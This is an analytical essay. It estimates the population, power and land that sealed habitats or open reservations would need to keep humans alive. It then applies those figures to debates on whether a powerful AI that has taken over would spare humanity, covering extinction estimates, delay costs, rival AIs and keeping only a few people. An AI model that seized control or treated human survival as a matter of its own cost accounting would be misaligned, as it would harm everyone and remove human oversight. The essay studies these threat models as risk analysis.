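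Freedom is harder to provide than health. To choose where they live, whom they live with and who governs them, people need somewhere else to go and some power over the habitat's operator. Estimates of land and electricity include neither. A habitat could keep its residents healthy at very low cost while giving them no way to leave and no say in how it is run.

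## From a crew to a lasting population: totals for sealed habitats and open land

A crew of four or eight can live in a sealed habitat for a year or two, but a population that lasts for centuries must also raise children, survive disasters and pass on its skills. Estimates of the smallest such population range from about 100 to more than 40,000 people. Even the highest estimate is tiny compared with the eight billion people alive, so an operator's total costs depend mostly on how many people it chooses to keep.

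### How many people a lasting population needs

Most estimates come from research on generation ships, imagined starships whose crews would live and die on the way to another star. The anthropologist John Moore simulated small closed groups and concluded that a 200-year voyage should start with 150 to 180 people, as Marin reports in *HERITAGE* (2017).

Marin and Beluffi (2018), in *Computing the minimal crew*, reduced the number to 98 for a voyage of 6,300 years. In each simulated year, their program removes people who die, pairs men and women at random, rejects couples who are too closely related and determines whether the others have a child. While the ship holds fewer than 450 people, 90% of its capacity, women have three children on average. At 450, new pregnancies stop until someone dies. In year 2500, a disaster kills 30% of the crew. Marin and Beluffi simulated 100 voyages for each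 starting number. With 50 people, about half the voyages succeeded. With 68 or more, at least 94% did, and with 98 they all did.

Those 100 successes in a row don't prove that 98 people are safe, since a 3% risk of failure would still produce the same result about one time in 20. The ship also had to support several times the 98 people who set out, because the population on successful voyages eventually grew to about 450.

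Marin and Beluffi allowed no inbreeding, but their program must have ignored distant relatives. Seven generations back, a family tree has 128 places, which 98 founders can't fill without repeats. Over thousands of years these distant relationships add up. The standard formula for the average inbreeding that accumulates is:

inbreeding after t generations = 1 − (1 − 1 ÷ 2N)ᵗ

Here N is roughly the number of people who breed. If 260 of the 450 people do, inbreeding reaches 29% after 175 generations, more than the 25% for a child of a brother and sister. In a population of 10,000 it would reach 1.5%. Inbreeding that builds up this slowly does less harm than the same amount in one generation, because natural selection has time to remove some harmful genes. Still, Marin and Beluffi call 98 a lower limit, since their program leaves out mutation and the random loss of genes.

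Cameron Smith's estimate is hundreds of times higher, although it covers a voyage of only 150 years, or about five generations. His *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging* (2014) gives a range of 14,000 to 44,000 people and recommends 40,000. By the formula above, even 450 people would accumulate only about 1% inbreeding in five generations, so gradual inbreeding can't explain most of the difference. Smith wanted a large margin so that the population would stay healthy and genetically diverse after at least one severe catastrophe. Centauri Dreams' *Optimal Worldship Populations* (2014) quotes him saying that 10,000 could also succeed, even after a bad epidemic. Marin and Beluffi object that Smith multiplied statistics together instead of simulating many voyages, but the disaster in their own simulation struck when the ship was already full,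 which made it easy to survive.

Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, calculated how many people could do all the work of living on Mars without help from Earth. Settlers can share a water plant or an iron furnace, so the work per person falls as their number grows. They can survive if:

sum over all activities of (hours for one person alone ÷ nᵃ) < 31.25% of the year

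Here n is the number of settlers and a measures how easily they can share each activity. The limit of 31.25% equals 14 hours a day, five days a week, with a quarter of the population unable to work. These hours include childcare, cooking and social life, which take up half the total in a group of 110, the smallest that passes the test.

Salotti calls the result a rough estimate, and it depends heavily on a. If a were 0.5 for every activity, doubling the work would raise the minimum from 110 people to 440. The 110 is close to Marin and Beluffi's 98 only by coincidence, because Salotti's figure is based on labour and theirs on family trees. Salotti's limit would not apply to an operator whose machines did the work.

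Stored eggs, sperm or embryos would also remove most of the genetic limit. In an essay on generation ships, Tolley imagines a line of women who each bear one daughter from a frozen bank, so that only about four are alive at any time. He would raise this to 30 or 40 for safety. On arrival, women who each had ten daughters could build a population of a million in about 150 years. Tolley puts the supplies for four women over 250 years at 125 tonnes, but at his own rate of 0.2 tonnes of food per person per year, the food alone would weigh 200 tonnes. Nobody has stored embryos for centuries, and a group of four would be very lonely.

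Habitats that exchange residents share a gene pool, so the genetic minimum applies to their combined population. A reasonable figure is 10,000 people for an operator who wants a safe margin without relying on frozen embryos. It is well above the estimates of about 100 and twice the 5,000 that *Mars Colonization* cites from Impey, but below Smith's preferred 40,000.

### Electricity for ten thousand, a million or eight billion people

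The earlier evidence suggests three values for electric power per person:

- 2 kW would cover about 1 kW for food made without plants and 1 kW for air, water, waste treatment and living quarters. No crew has tested such a diet.
- 10 kW would cover about 8 kW for wheat under current lamps, including pumps and cooling, and 2 kW for everything else.
- 250 kW is roughly what Biosphere 2 used with its first crew.

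| People | At 2 kW each | At 10 kW each | At 250 kW each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 MW | 100 MW | 2.5 GW |
| 1 million | 2 GW | 10 GW | 250 GW |
| 8 billion | 16 TW | 80 TW | 2,000 TW |

The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 TW and generates about 3.5 TW of electricity. At 10 kW each, 10,000 people would need as much electricity as one large data centre, and a million would need 0.3% of the world's electricity. Eight billion would need four times the world's current energy use.

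Power use at real outposts suggests that 10 kW is a sensible middle value. Meyer lists 6.8 kW per person for McMurdo Station in Antarctica and 9 to 13 kW for the space station. Both save power by importing their food, but they also run laboratories and other equipment that survival doesn't require.

Earth intercepts about 174,000 TW of sunlight, and the Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts in all directions. For eight billion people, the totals compare as follows:

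| | At 2 kW each | At 10 kW each | At 250 kW each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple of current world energy use | 0.8 | 4 | 100 |
| Share of the sunlight Earth intercepts | 0.009% | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| Share of the Sun's output | 4 parts in 100 trillion | 2 parts in 10 trillion | 5 parts in a trillion |
| Area of solar farm on Earth | 1.6 million km² | 8 million km² | 200 million km² |

The 0.05% understates the land needed on Earth. Lovat and colleagues estimate that a solar farm delivers 10 watts per square metre. At that rate, a farm delivering 80 TW would cover 5% of the planet's land, slightly more than the area of Australia. Night, clouds, gaps between panels and losses in the panels account for the difference. At 250 kW per person, the farm would be larger than all the land on Earth, so solar farms on land could not support eight billion people in copies of Biosphere 2.

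Panels in space avoid night and weather. Meyer uses a figure of 286 watts per square metre at Earth's distance from the Sun, so a person who needs 10 kW would need 35 m² of panels. Eight billion people would need 280,000 km², slightly less than the area of Italy.

The habitats would also have to release all this energy as heat. If the power came from nuclear reactors on Earth, 80 TW would add 0.16 watts per square metre of the planet's surface. The warming would be small compared with that from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, which adds about 4 watts per square metre. Generating 2,000 TW would cause about as much warming as that doubling.

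### Crops, equipment and what scale can save

A lasting population includes children and old people, who eat less than astronauts. Marin, Beluffi and colleagues simulated people of all ages in *Numerical constraints on the size of generation ships from total energy expenditure* (2019). They found that 400 people, with very active adults, would eat 357 million kcal a year, or 2,445 kcal per person per day. This is almost the same as the plant diet in Miyajima's lunar farm. A less active population would need perhaps 10% less.

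The next table uses 40 to 80 m² of crops per person under lamps and 310 m² under Biosphere 2's weak sunlight. The equipment figure comes from Miyajima's design, which has 2.1 tonnes of lamps, shelves, pumps and other farm machinery per person.

| People | Crops under lamps (km²) | Crops under glass (km²) | Farm equipment (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.4–0.8 | 3.1 | 21,000 |
| 1 million | 40–80 | 310 | 2.1 million |
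| 8 billion | 320,000–640,000 | 2.5 million | 17 billion |

Lamp-lit crops for everyone would take up 2 to 4% as much area as the world's present cropland, and stacking them on shelves would reduce the ground they cover. The equipment would be a bigger obstacle. It would weigh 17 billion tonnes, about nine years of world steel production, not counting homes, power plants and waste treatment. The farms would also need 460 million tonnes of spare parts a year, based on the 57 kg per person per year in Miyajima's three-layer design. These masses come from a paper design for six people on the Moon, so they show only the rough size of the task. Nobody has published a measured equipment mass for a complete habitat, which would be a better basis.

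Larger groups can save on equipment and upkeep by sharing clinics and spare parts, as described earlier. A larger building also needs less wall per person. With Yuegong-1's 125 m³ of air per person, a spherical habitat would need 76 m² of wall per person for four people and 7.6 m² per person for 4,000.

But food production doesn't become much more efficient with scale. Each person still needs the same amount of food, and plants use light no better in a large farm than in a small one. Designs for larger groups therefore set aside similar crop areas per person. *A Systems Design for a Prototype Space Colony*, a 1976 design for 1,000 people, has 38 m² of farm per person, not counting walkways or storage. *Supplementing Closed Ecological Life Support Systems with In-Situ Resources on the Moon* describes a 528 m² greenhouse for 18 people, or 29 m² each.

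Cooling can become harder as a habitat grows. At 10 kW per person, each square metre of wall would have to lose 130 watts in the sphere for four people and 1,300 watts in the sphere for 4,000, about as much as full sunlight delivers in space. A large habitat therefore needs pumps and separate radiators, unless the operator builds many smaller habitats instead.

### Designs for about a thousand people

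The 1976 colony is a useful check on the electricity total because its designers listed every use. *A Systems Design for a Prototype Space Colony* gives 5.6 kW of electricity per person:

| Use | Electric power per person (kW) |
|---|---|
| Running the colony | 2.0 |
| Industry | 1.1 |
| Homes | 0.9 |
| Other uses | 0.8 |
| Shops and services | 0.7 |
| Transport | 0.1 |
| **Total** | **5.6** |

The total excludes temperature control. It also excludes light for the crops, because mirrors would send in about 28 kW of sunlight per person for 18 hours a day. A little under half of sunlight is usable for photosynthesis, so current lamps would need about 13 kW to replace it. That would raise the total to nearly 19 kW, about twice the middle estimate. But the design includes industry and shops as well as life support, and its crops receive more light than efficient growing requires.

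More recently, the Initiative for Interstellar Studies, a British non-profit, held a competition to design a generation ship for a 250-year voyage. Project Hyperion's *Design Competition Results 2025* (2025) sets the population at 1,000 people, plus or minus 500. Davies (2025), in *Project Hyperion Competition Results*, gives 500 to 15,000, which is probably a misprint. Even 1,500 is only about a tenth of the low end of Smith's range, but Tolley traces the competition's figure to Smith's work. Tolley also quotes a paper from the project that recommends about 1,000 people because smaller crews would be precarious for several generations.

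The winning design, Chrysalis, is a cylinder 58 km long and 6 km across that weighs 2.4 billion tonnes, according to Universe Today's *The Winners of the Project Hyperion Generation Ship Competition have been Announced!*. That is 1.6 million tonnes for each of its 1,500 people. The weight is of little use for estimating a minimum because it includes the whole starship, not just the part where people would live. It may also be inconsistent with the ship's size. The cylinder's average density would be about 1.5 kg per cubic metre, little more than air, so most of it would have to be vacuum or extremely light.

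Chrysalis's inhabitants would eat a mostly vegetarian diet and compost their waste in the farm's soil. Centauri Dreams' *Chrysalis* (2025) says closed life support is as big a problem as propulsion for such a ship. Chrysalis also relies on fusion reactors that don't yet exist, as Thaler points out in *Proposed spacecraft could carry up to 2,400 people on a one-way trip*. The second-placed team put hydroponic farms in the core of a ship with two rotating rings, each 500 m across. The third-placed team planned to make food and oxygen with algae inside a hollow asteroid.

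These entries show how designers would arrange a society of a thousand people, but they add little evidence about its cost. The rules required an architect, an engineer and a social scientist on each team. Tolley objects that neither the teams nor the judges had to include a biology expert.

Tolley also cites a review of Avalon, a space colony for 10,000 people designed by members of the British Interplanetary Society. Microbes there would turn 43 kg of the crops' nitrogen into gas each day. The gas would stay in the colony's air, and turning one person's share back into fertiliser would take only a few watts. Tolley nevertheless counts it as lost material, which for 1,000 people would come to 390 tonnes over 250 years. Material that leaked into space, however, could not be recovered.

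### Open land

People on a reservation, an area of open land on a still habitable Earth, would need none of this equipment. The world has about 1.6 billion hectares of cropland, or roughly 2,000 m² per person, some of which is used to grow animal feed and fuel. Marin and colleagues calculate the same area per person for a mixed diet from ordinary farming. They consider this a good match for a United Nations figure of 5,000 m² for a Western diet, although that figure is two and a half times as large.

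A plainer diet takes much less land. For people who ate only sweet potatoes, Marin and colleagues calculate 460 to 630 m² each, with a third of the land resting at any time. Leger and colleagues' yields imply a similar area for wheat, 640 m² of average field. Neither crop alone would be a healthy diet, but by these figures 1,000 m² could feed a person on a simple diet.

Marin and colleagues also estimate that growing sweet potatoes with their roots in a nutrient mist would take only 24 to 30 m² per person. That figure is doubtful because it is based partly on a trial in which researchers counted small seed potatoes instead of weighing the food. The estimate also leaves out the electricity for lamps.

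At 10 kW per person, a sealed habitat on Earth would need a solar farm of 1,000 m² for each resident, besides the habitat itself. An open field could therefore feed someone from the same area of land, without panels, lamps or glass. The planet also does for nothing much of what a sealed habitat's machines must do:

- **Air.** Earth's atmosphere is so large that if plants stopped making oxygen, eight billion people would take nearly 90,000 years to breathe it down from 21 to 17%. Their carbon dioxide would take over 10,000 years to reach 5,000 parts per million, if nothing absorbed it.
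- **Water.** A year's rainfall of 700 mm puts 700 tonnes of fresh water on 1,000 m² of land. On Miyajima's lunar farm, machines would have to condense about 77 tonnes of water vapour per person per year.
- **Temperature.** Wind and open sky carry away the heat of sunlit crops, which in Biosphere 2 took large chillers and fans. People in mild climates need little more than clothes, shelter and some fuel.
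- **Waste.** Soil microbes turn manure and straw back into nutrients, and the air around them is too large for their breathing to endanger anyone.

An operator would have to supply very little, since farmers lived without electricity for thousands of years. Medicine, tools and fertiliser would make life safer and yields more reliable. Droughts and crop diseases would still occur, so the population would need stored food or deliveries from elsewhere.

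At 2,000 m² of cropland each, the areas are:

| People | Cropland (km²) | Share of Earth's land |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | 0.00001% |
| 1 million | 2,000 | 0.001% |
| 8 billion | 16 million | 11% |

A generous reservation would also have forests, rivers and towns. With ten times as much land, a million people would have 20,000 km², about the area of Slovenia and only 0.013% of Earth's land.

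But setting aside the land is not enough, because a million people in one small region would still depend on air, rain and temperatures that the rest of the planet helps to maintain. The operator could not cover most of Earth with machines, poison the air or heat the surface without eventually harming them. If it ran 1,000 TW of industry on nuclear power at the surface, 50 times what humanity uses now, the heat alone would have about half the warming effect of doubling carbon dioxide.

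An operator that maintains a reservation therefore mainly gives up other uses of the land, the sunlight and the planet itself. This loss hardly depends on how many people live there, because keeping Earth habitable for 10,000 people restricts industry almost as much as keeping it habitable for a billion. In sealed habitats, by contrast, running costs rise with each additional person.

An operator that could build in space could move its industry there and leave Earth alone. It would give up the sunlight that reaches Earth, which is about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. Sealed habitats for eight billion people, at 10 kW per person, would use about 1/2,000 of the power in that sunlight, but somebody would have to build and maintain them.

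## Whether low cost means that a powerful AI would keep people alive

In debates on AI takeover, some people expect humans to survive because survival is so cheap. Their argument has three steps:

1. Keeping people alive would take a tiny share of the resources that a powerful AI eventually controls.
2. Such an AI would probably have at least a slight reason to keep them alive.
3. An agent with even a slight reason to do something will do it if the cost is small enough.

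Results from sealed habitats can test the first step and part of the third, but they provide no evidence on the second, where the two sides disagree most.

### The estimates and the reply

Nate Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), argues that an AI indifferent to people would destroy them as a side effect of its own projects, for example by burning living things for energy or blocking the Sun. In a comment on the post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimates that killing people would increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. He notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more than that on things they barely care about. Even so, he puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

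Ryan Greenblatt, who works at an AI safety non-profit, gives a fuller estimate in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He expects the main cost of keeping people alive to be a delay in the AI's industrial expansion, probably of less than a month and very likely of less than a year. He gives an 85% chance that the AI has a slight reason to pay this cost, and a 20% chance that a slight reason isn't enough. The chance that such a reason exists and saves people is therefore:

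0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, or about 70%

After allowing for stronger motives and other dangers, Greenblatt arrives at these rough chances of extinction after a takeover:

| Cause | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Side effects of industrial expansion | 15% |
| The takeover itself, including failed attempts | 5% |
| AIs that want to kill people or change them drastically | 4% |
| **Total** | **About 25%** |

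He also expects about half of all people to die, averaged over the possible outcomes, and calls the subject very speculative. Only the first row depends much on the price of life support. A slight wish to keep people alive would not stop an AI from killing those who stood in the way of its takeover.

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accept that the cost would be small but argue that a powerful AI would still need a reason to keep people alive. Their online supplement to the book, *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, compares preserving humans to keeping forty-one stones in your house, which you have no reason to do even though it would cost you almost nothing. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky makes the same point with money. Earth receives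 about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. The same share of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be $77, and Arnault won't send you that just because he can afford to.

### Eight hundred gigawatts

Yudkowsky and Soares put the power needed to keep eight billion people alive at 800 gigawatts, or 100 watts per person. This is metabolic power, which excludes the energy needed to produce the food. The middle estimate for a sealed habitat is 10 kW per person, or 80 TW for everyone, which is a hundred times as much.

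This correction makes a great difference on Earth, because 800 gigawatts is less than a quarter of the electricity the world generates, while 80 terawatts is 23 times all of it. But habitats for everyone would still use only 2 parts in 10 trillion of the Sun's output, which is less than the smallest share in Christiano's range.

Leaving Earth its sunlight would use far more energy than running those habitats. If the AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, it would also have to leave a gap that followed Earth around its orbit. According to the supplement, such a gap would be possible but hard to arrange, and the collectors' waste heat would cook Earth unless the AI aimed it elsewhere.

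The gap would also need to be much wider than Earth, because sunlight reaches us from the Sun's whole face. For collectors at Mercury's distance, the gap would be about 850,000 km across. If the AI left a fixed band open instead of a moving gap, the band would take up about 0.7% of the sphere around the Sun. Collectors beyond Earth's orbit could catch nearly all the light that missed Earth, so the AI would lose little energy, but it would have to plan the whole structure around one planet.

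### What a month of delay costs

For an AI that wants to spread through the universe, time is more valuable than electricity. Light leaving Earth today can eventually reach galaxies that are now up to about 16.5 billion light years away. Cosmic expansion puts everything beyond that permanently out of reach. Each year of waiting reduces the distance by about one light year, and the volume within reach depends on the cube of the distance, so the share lost is about:

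3 × (1 ÷ 16.5 billion) = 1.8 parts in 10 billion per year

A month's delay therefore loses the AI about 1.5 parts in 100 billion of its eventual resources. This supports Greenblatt's claim that the delay would lose it well under a billionth, since losing a full billionth would take more than five years. A comment on *Quick polls on AGI doom* (2025) puts the loss from a month's delay at one part in a trillion, which by this calculation is the loss from about two days.

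The absolute loss is enormous, however. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* estimates that about 4 billion galaxies are within reach. If each has 100 billion stars, a month's delay would put about 6 billion stars out of reach, whereas running habitats for everyone would take a tiny fraction of one star's output. Greenblatt is therefore right that the AI would lose most from delay, and the most important thing about a habitat is how long it takes to build.

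### Early cost and late cost

Nobody has measured how quickly habitats for millions of people could be built, but the mass of their equipment allows a rough estimate. Miyajima's lunar farm needs 2.1 tonnes of equipment per person, and the world makes about 1.9 billion tonnes of steel a year. The table shows how long it would take to make that mass of steel at today's rate and with an industry 100 times as large.

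| People sheltered | Farm equipment (tonnes) | Time at today's output | Time at 100 times today's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 21,000 | 6 minutes | 4 seconds |
| 1 million | 2.1 million | 10 hours | 6 minutes |
| 8 billion | 17 billion | 9 years | 1 month |

An AI that had just taken power might have little more than today's factories, and it would want them for making robots, chips and power plants. Sheltering everyone would take the factories' whole output for years. Once the AI had built far more industry, the same shelters would be a minor project.

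The AI could probably wait for its industry to grow before making farm equipment for everyone. If energy use grew in step with output, an industry 100 times today's size would release about 2,000 TW of heat, enough to warm Earth roughly as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Most people could survive that for a while, provided the industry did not also poison the air or water. The AI could then make everyone's farm equipment with about a month of its total output. Homes, power plants and waste treatment would take more output, and lamps and pumps are harder to make than plain steel. Greenblatt's upper limit of a year therefore fits the engineering record better than his figure of less than a month.

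The AI could save time by putting people in shelters that recycle air and water but rely on stored food instead of a farm. These shelters would need about 0.7 kW per person. A year's dry food for eight billion people would weigh about 2.3 billion tonnes, somewhat less than the world's annual grain harvest.

Greenblatt ranks ways of keeping people alive by how much the AI would have to give up. Preserving Earth ranks highest, followed by physical shelters and then uploads, which are brain scans run as software. He suggests that uploads might take about a trillionth of the AI's resources. But if we count equipment instead of delay, open land requires much less than shelters, because Earth already supplies air, rain and soil. While the AI has few factories, it therefore gives up the least by leaving people physically alive where they are. Shelters become the smaller sacrifice only when the AI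 wants to use the planet for something else.

People would be in most danger once an AI starts taking Earth apart. A comment on Yudkowsky's post argues that air and food would then become complex, expensive products, so an AI willing to pay a dollar for someone's survival might refuse to pay for a space habitat. The life-support record supports the claim about air and food, but whether the AI would refuse depends on how much its industry has grown by then.

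Keeping people comfortable would take more material than keeping them alive. *The cost of O'Neil habitation* (Liu, 2025) estimates that a suburban plot inside a rotating space habitat would need about 500 tonnes of soil and 100 tonnes of water. For a household of four, that is 150 tonnes per person, about 70 times the mass of the lunar farm's equipment. Eight billion people would need 1.2 trillion tonnes, roughly a millionth of the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid. An AI could supply this easily if it mined asteroids, but not if it still relied on factories on Earth.

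### Impatient and competing AIs

A month's delay is a small loss only for a patient AI. If an AI valued the future 3% less for each year it had to wait, as an economist might, it would lose about 0.25% of everything it hoped to gain by waiting a month. That is more than 100 million times the loss from receding galaxies. Greenblatt lists such impatience among the reasons why a slight motive to keep people alive might not save them. He adds that impatient AIs would be less interested in taking over and more willing to make deals with humans.

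Competition could have the same effect. Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, because an AI that develops even a few days faster can end up with a much larger share of the resources. Suppose two rivals' industries double in size every month. If one uses a month's output to build shelters for everyone, it ends up half the size of the other. An AI with a rival could therefore lose the contest by building shelters that would take only a hundred-billionth of the future resources of an AI without one.

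If the rival AIs could agree to split the work, neither would fall behind. Greenblatt therefore considers a race dangerous only if the AIs can't coordinate and the shelters would take a substantial share of their resources. Even in a race, an AI could shelter 10,000 people in almost no time.

### Shelter as a standing commitment

An AI that built a shelter would have to keep choosing to maintain it for as long as anyone lived inside. Every long closed life-support experiment so far has needed corrections, and none has lasted much more than two years. Greenblatt's shelters would have to last longer than any of them unless the AI soon moved people somewhere better.

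The AI's motive would have to last too. If there were a 0.1% chance each year that it lost interest or found a better use for the habitat, the chance that the habitat would still be running after 1,000 years would be 37%. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that AIs that can prevent unwanted changes in their own values would keep even a minimal concern for people indefinitely. That is plausible, but an AI that started out indifferent would stay indifferent for the same reason.

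Greenblatt also thinks it possible, but unlikely, that an AI would care slightly about people and still never get around to helping them. Human organisations rarely do a good job of small, cheap tasks unrelated to their main work, but he thinks an AI in the middle of a huge industrial expansion could spare the attention more easily. A reservation on open land would need less attention than a sealed habitat, though the AI would still have to limit its industry elsewhere on the planet.

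Soares also argues that people who had built one superintelligence might build another, and he thinks that taking them apart would be easier than guarding against this. Another commenter replies that several superintelligent guards per person, who could also run the habitat, would use little energy compared with the person's metabolism. Life support takes much more power than metabolism alone, about 10 kW per person, which strengthens the reply. If each resident's guards used another 10 kW, the total would only double. Guarding a sealed habitat would also be fairly easy, because the operator controls the electricity and materials that residents would need to build anything dangerous.

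### Whether a slight reason is enough

In the third step of the argument, "a slight reason" can mean two things. An AI might devote a small share of its resources to people, however rich it became, as some families give a fixed percentage of their income to charity. Christiano and Greenblatt have something like this in mind. Or it might slightly prefer a universe with people to one without them, if everything else were the same. It would then weigh keeping people alive against the 6 billion stars it would lose through a month's delay, and would probably choose the stars.

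Yudkowsky and Soares write that a superintelligence would spare the 800 gigawatts to keep people alive only if it cared about that more than about anything else it could do with the power. On this view, the AI's wealth doesn't matter, because it always has another use for the next gigawatt. The small amount of power needed therefore makes human survival likely only if the AI reserves some of its resources for people.

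Critics of Yudkowsky's example point out that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, so rich agents do sometimes have a budget for giving. That sum is about 0.06% of his fortune, over a million times the share of the Sun's output that reaches Earth. But Arnault chose the causes himself, and his whole fortune would cover only about 2.2 billion requests for $77. Critics also object that people would be asking an AI to let them keep something they already have, and refusing that seems harsher than refusing a gift.

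*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* (2024) reprints an exchange between Christiano and Soares on whether AIs would devote even a tiny share of their resources to what humans want. Christiano thinks that humans would collectively devote much more than a millionth of their resources to what weaker creatures want. Humans are the only example we have of a highly intelligent mind, so he finds it strange to be confident that AIs would be a million times less kind. AIs also learn by imitating humans, and their training rewards them for being kind to people, or at least for appearing so. He adds that if an AI devoted only a trillionth of its resources to kindness, the amount would be too small for competition to eliminate.

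Soares replies that an AI could care about people's preferences in many ways, most of which would not keep them alive and well. For example, it might grant everyone's wishes, and only people who wished very carefully would avoid harm. It might also find something similar that it liked better. Soares says he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish develop into beings that understood friendship. He isn't sure he would put his confidence in his overall view above 90%.

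Christiano's argument is a good reason to doubt that extinction is nearly certain. It is a weaker reason to expect survival, because we can infer little from one example of a kind species about minds that develop differently. Soares's reply is persuasive about how specific the motive would have to be, but he gives no way to estimate how often training would produce it.

*Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) is more optimistic than either side. It finds no obvious reason for a sane AI to kill beings that don't threaten it, and says that keeping humans happy or well would probably take negligible resources. It notes that even selfish humans set aside large areas for conservation. The paper's discussion of possible outcomes gives no figures for the resources needed, and the comparison with conservation can also support the opposite conclusion,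 since humans have wiped out many species that they could easily have saved.

### Trade as a reason to keep people

An AI might also keep people alive because it expected something in return. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models an AI that wants goods that people produce and that it can either buy or steal. If people can credibly threaten to produce only enough to live on, a patient AI does better by paying in advance. People fare worse when they can't punish the AI for cheating, and worse still when they have no way to leave.

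Residents of a sealed habitat would be in the weakest position, since they could not leave and the operator would control their air. Their work would also have to be worth more than the resources needed to keep them alive. Yudkowsky compares people to horses, many of which were sent to glue factories once cars made their labour worth less than their hay. The 10 kW needed to support one person could instead run several of today's most powerful AI chips, so human labour would probably be worth less to a superintelligence than the power it required.

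Other intelligent beings could give an AI a stronger reason to keep people alive. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* argues that even a selfish AI might spare its makers if it thought it might one day meet aliens or their AIs. The aliens might pay for living humans, or might trust an AI more if it had treated its makers well. Greenblatt lists such trade among the main possible reasons an AI might be slightly motivated to keep people alive. Soares accepts that an AI might sell aliens copies of people's brains, but most of those people would regard what happened to them before the sale as death.

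### Why only a few people might survive

A reason to keep humans is not always a reason to keep all of them. How many an AI would keep depends on what it wants:

| What the AI wants | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| To respect the wishes of people now alive | Everyone who wants to live |
| To keep the human species going | About 10,000 people, or fewer with frozen embryos |
| To have something to trade with aliens | Perhaps a small colony or stored brain scans |
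| To study humans | Perhaps a small group, records and tissue samples |

In one outcome in *Quick polls on AGI doom*, an AI keeps about a thousand people in a space station forever. In another, it shelters a thousand people in a bunker while its industry overheats Earth, and they later repopulate the planet. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* lists a "zookeeper" outcome in which the AI keeps and looks after only some people. A reply in the discussion of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that a stingy AI could let everyone die and later restart humanity from genetic data and internet archives.

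The AI is most likely to keep only some people alive if it has to choose early or during a race, when it could easily shelter 10,000 people but not everyone. Once it controls the resources of a solar system, saving money is no longer a good reason to leave anyone out, but by then the people it left out earlier might already be dead.

A commenter on the poll objects that such outcomes are unstable, because people who are powerless, worthless and in the way soon end up dead. A thousand people would not be much in the way, since at 10 kW each they would use 10 MW, less than many data centres use. But they would have no bargaining power and would be too few to be sure of surviving a serious accident.

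### What life-support experiments could change

Better experiments could settle much of the dispute about the resources needed early on to keep people alive. A measured equipment list for a complete habitat would replace the lunar design used for the nine-year estimate. A crew that lived mainly on food made with electricity would show whether 2 kW per person is realistic. Sealed runs lasting decades would show how much attention a shelter needs. These results would help determine how many people an AI could save while it was still short of factories, and how long it would have to delay its own plans.

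They could hardly change the late cost. Even if each person needed 10 MW, a thousand times the middle estimate, humanity would use about 2 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output, roughly half the share that Earth receives as sunlight. Soares and Christiano could therefore agree on every engineering figure and still disagree about whether people would survive.

Greenblatt's numbers imply a 68% chance that a powerful AI has a slight motive to keep people alive and that this motive saves them from industrial expansion. If keeping people alive cost nothing, impatience and competition would no longer matter, and the chance would rise to at most 85%. Cheaper life support can't reduce the remaining 15%, which is the chance that the AI has no such motive.
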